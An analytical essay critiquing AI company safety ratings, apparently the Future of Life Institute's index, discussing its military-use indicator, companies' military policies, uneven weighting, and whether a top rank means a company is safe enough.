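Raters could easily reduce this omission. A full assessment takes a lot of work, but they could list every company believed to have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing, such as California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and write "no public safety information" beside those that have published none. The list would still miss some companies because they don't disclose how much computing power they used. It would also miss armies and intelligence agencies that train their own models, and they are much less likely than companies to respond to public criticism.

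### Military use

Military AI can cause great harm even when everyone uses it as agreed with the developer and the system follows its instructions. This is neither misuse by a customer nor loss of control in the usual sense. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute added an indicator for military AI that covers what a company supplies to armed forces and what policies and safeguards apply. The evidence sheet shows how much companies' positions have changed.

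| Company | Change in policy | Limits it described by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; says its safeguards rule out powering autonomous weapons |
| Anthropic | Began supplying US defence agencies through Palantir, a defence software company, in November 2024 | No mass domestic surveillance; no fully autonomous weapons |
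| Meta | Opened its Llama models to US agencies and defence contractors in November 2024 | Countries must use the models ethically and follow international law |
| Google DeepMind | Google removed its pledge not to pursue weapons or surveillance in February 2025 | No domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight" |
| xAI | Has sought government work from the start | Emphasises capability over limits |
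| Mistral | Treats defence as a major part of its business | Chooses its customers but leaves use to them |

The institute put the indicator under Current Harms because armies already use these systems and people may already have died as a result. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic's Claude may have played a part in targeting a school in Minab, Iran, where a US strike killed many children in February 2026. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and a military investigation was still under way when the Index came out. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not break the company's rules because a person made the final decision.

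The institute's reasons for the indicator include the risks that a conflict will escalate and that people will lose meaningful control over the use of force. Neither is only a current harm, since both could lead to catastrophe, so the indicator's placement makes sense only for harm that has already happened. Military AI could also make a coup easier, because obedient machines could replace soldiers who might refuse an illegal order.

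The indicator can have only a small effect on a company's total. If all nine indicators in the domain counted equally, a company that improved from an F to an A on military use would gain about 0.07 points on the four-point scale. In practice the reviewers choose their own weights, and the Index reports that they explicitly took military work into account only for Anthropic. This seems uneven, because the Index reports nothing similar for companies with looser limits. Anthropic had refused a Pentagon demand to allow "any lawful use" of its models, and the Pentagon then named it a supply-chain risk. The Index also says xAI committed to military AI "without ideological constraints", but the Index's evidence sheet attributes those words to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

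A developer's rating can reasonably include its limits on military use and whether it can check that customers respect them. Anthropic's uncertainty about Minab suggests that the checking may be the weaker part. AI safety experts have no special authority on the political questions of whether a country should fight a particular war or whether a company should help it. Separate marks for the amount of military work and the quality of the safeguards would let readers judge the military work for themselves.

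### First place and still too dangerous

All the omissions so far could in principle become criteria. Even then, a score would measure only how carefully a company builds powerful AI, leaving out the more basic question of whether anyone should be building it. When AI Lab Watch launched in 2024, one commenter warned readers not to confuse the two, because the top-ranked company could still cause a catastrophe.

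Suppose three companies have a 1%, 3% and 5% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is almost 9% a year. If the two more dangerous companies became as careful as the leader, that chance would fall to about 3%. Ratings that helped bring this about would be very valuable. But if society would accept at most a 0.01% chance from any company, the leader's risk would still be a hundred times the limit, and readers couldn't tell this from its first-place ranking.

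A company can lead the ranking while the danger from its models grows. Anthropic came first in the July 2026 Index, and the next month it raised its own estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some insiders at the two highest-rated companies want the companies to stop training new models.

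The Future of Life Institute partly addresses this by grading against absolute standards, so its best overall grade is only a C+. But a C+ is a pass in school, and no grade on the scale means that a company should stop. In the Current Harms domain, a C means that serious harms are "mostly controlled". That may be tolerable for harms that people can recover from, but not for one that could kill most of humanity.

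Companies can also advertise a high rank. One of the Index's reviewers criticised "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than alternatives even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks. A rating could encourage this if customers took "safer than its rivals" to mean "safe".

Someone who believes powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does has good reason to care mainly about the ranking, because it shows who would be the least dangerous builder. Someone who thinks governments could still stop or slow the work will care more about whether even the best builder is safe enough. A score cannot settle this disagreement, but a rater could also report separately whether each company has shown that its risk is below a stated limit. At present, the answer for every company would be no. That would not help anyone choose between companies, but it would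 help a legislator decide whether to let any of them continue.

### Whether a longer list would help

Raters can reply that they must score only what they can observe. The Future of Life Institute says it chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies. Scoring secret loyalties or security from rumours would reward companies with good reputations and could do more harm than leaving them out.

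This is a good argument against guessing, but it does not justify all the omissions. Outsiders can see which companies have published nothing and whether a framework describes a search for unknown risks. Even when the evidence is missing, a rater can print "not known" beside a company's score, which is much less misleading than an average that leaves the subject out.

The other objection is that a longer list would draw attention away from misuse and loss of control. Half of the Index's six domains are closely related to them. If the institute added three equally weighted domains for seizures of power, gradual disempowerment and military use, that share would fall to a third. A company could then offset weak protection against biological attacks with a good policy on employment. Two companies with very different practices could also get the same total score.

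Raters can avoid the dilution by keeping some findings out of the total. How a developer handles unknown risks and unreleased models should count towards the existing scores, because it is part of preventing misuse and loss of control. Seizures of power should have a separate score, since the company's leaders may be the threat and the evidence has to come from someone they do not control. Gradual disempowerment is better suited to a regular study of the whole economy, with developers supplying some of the data.
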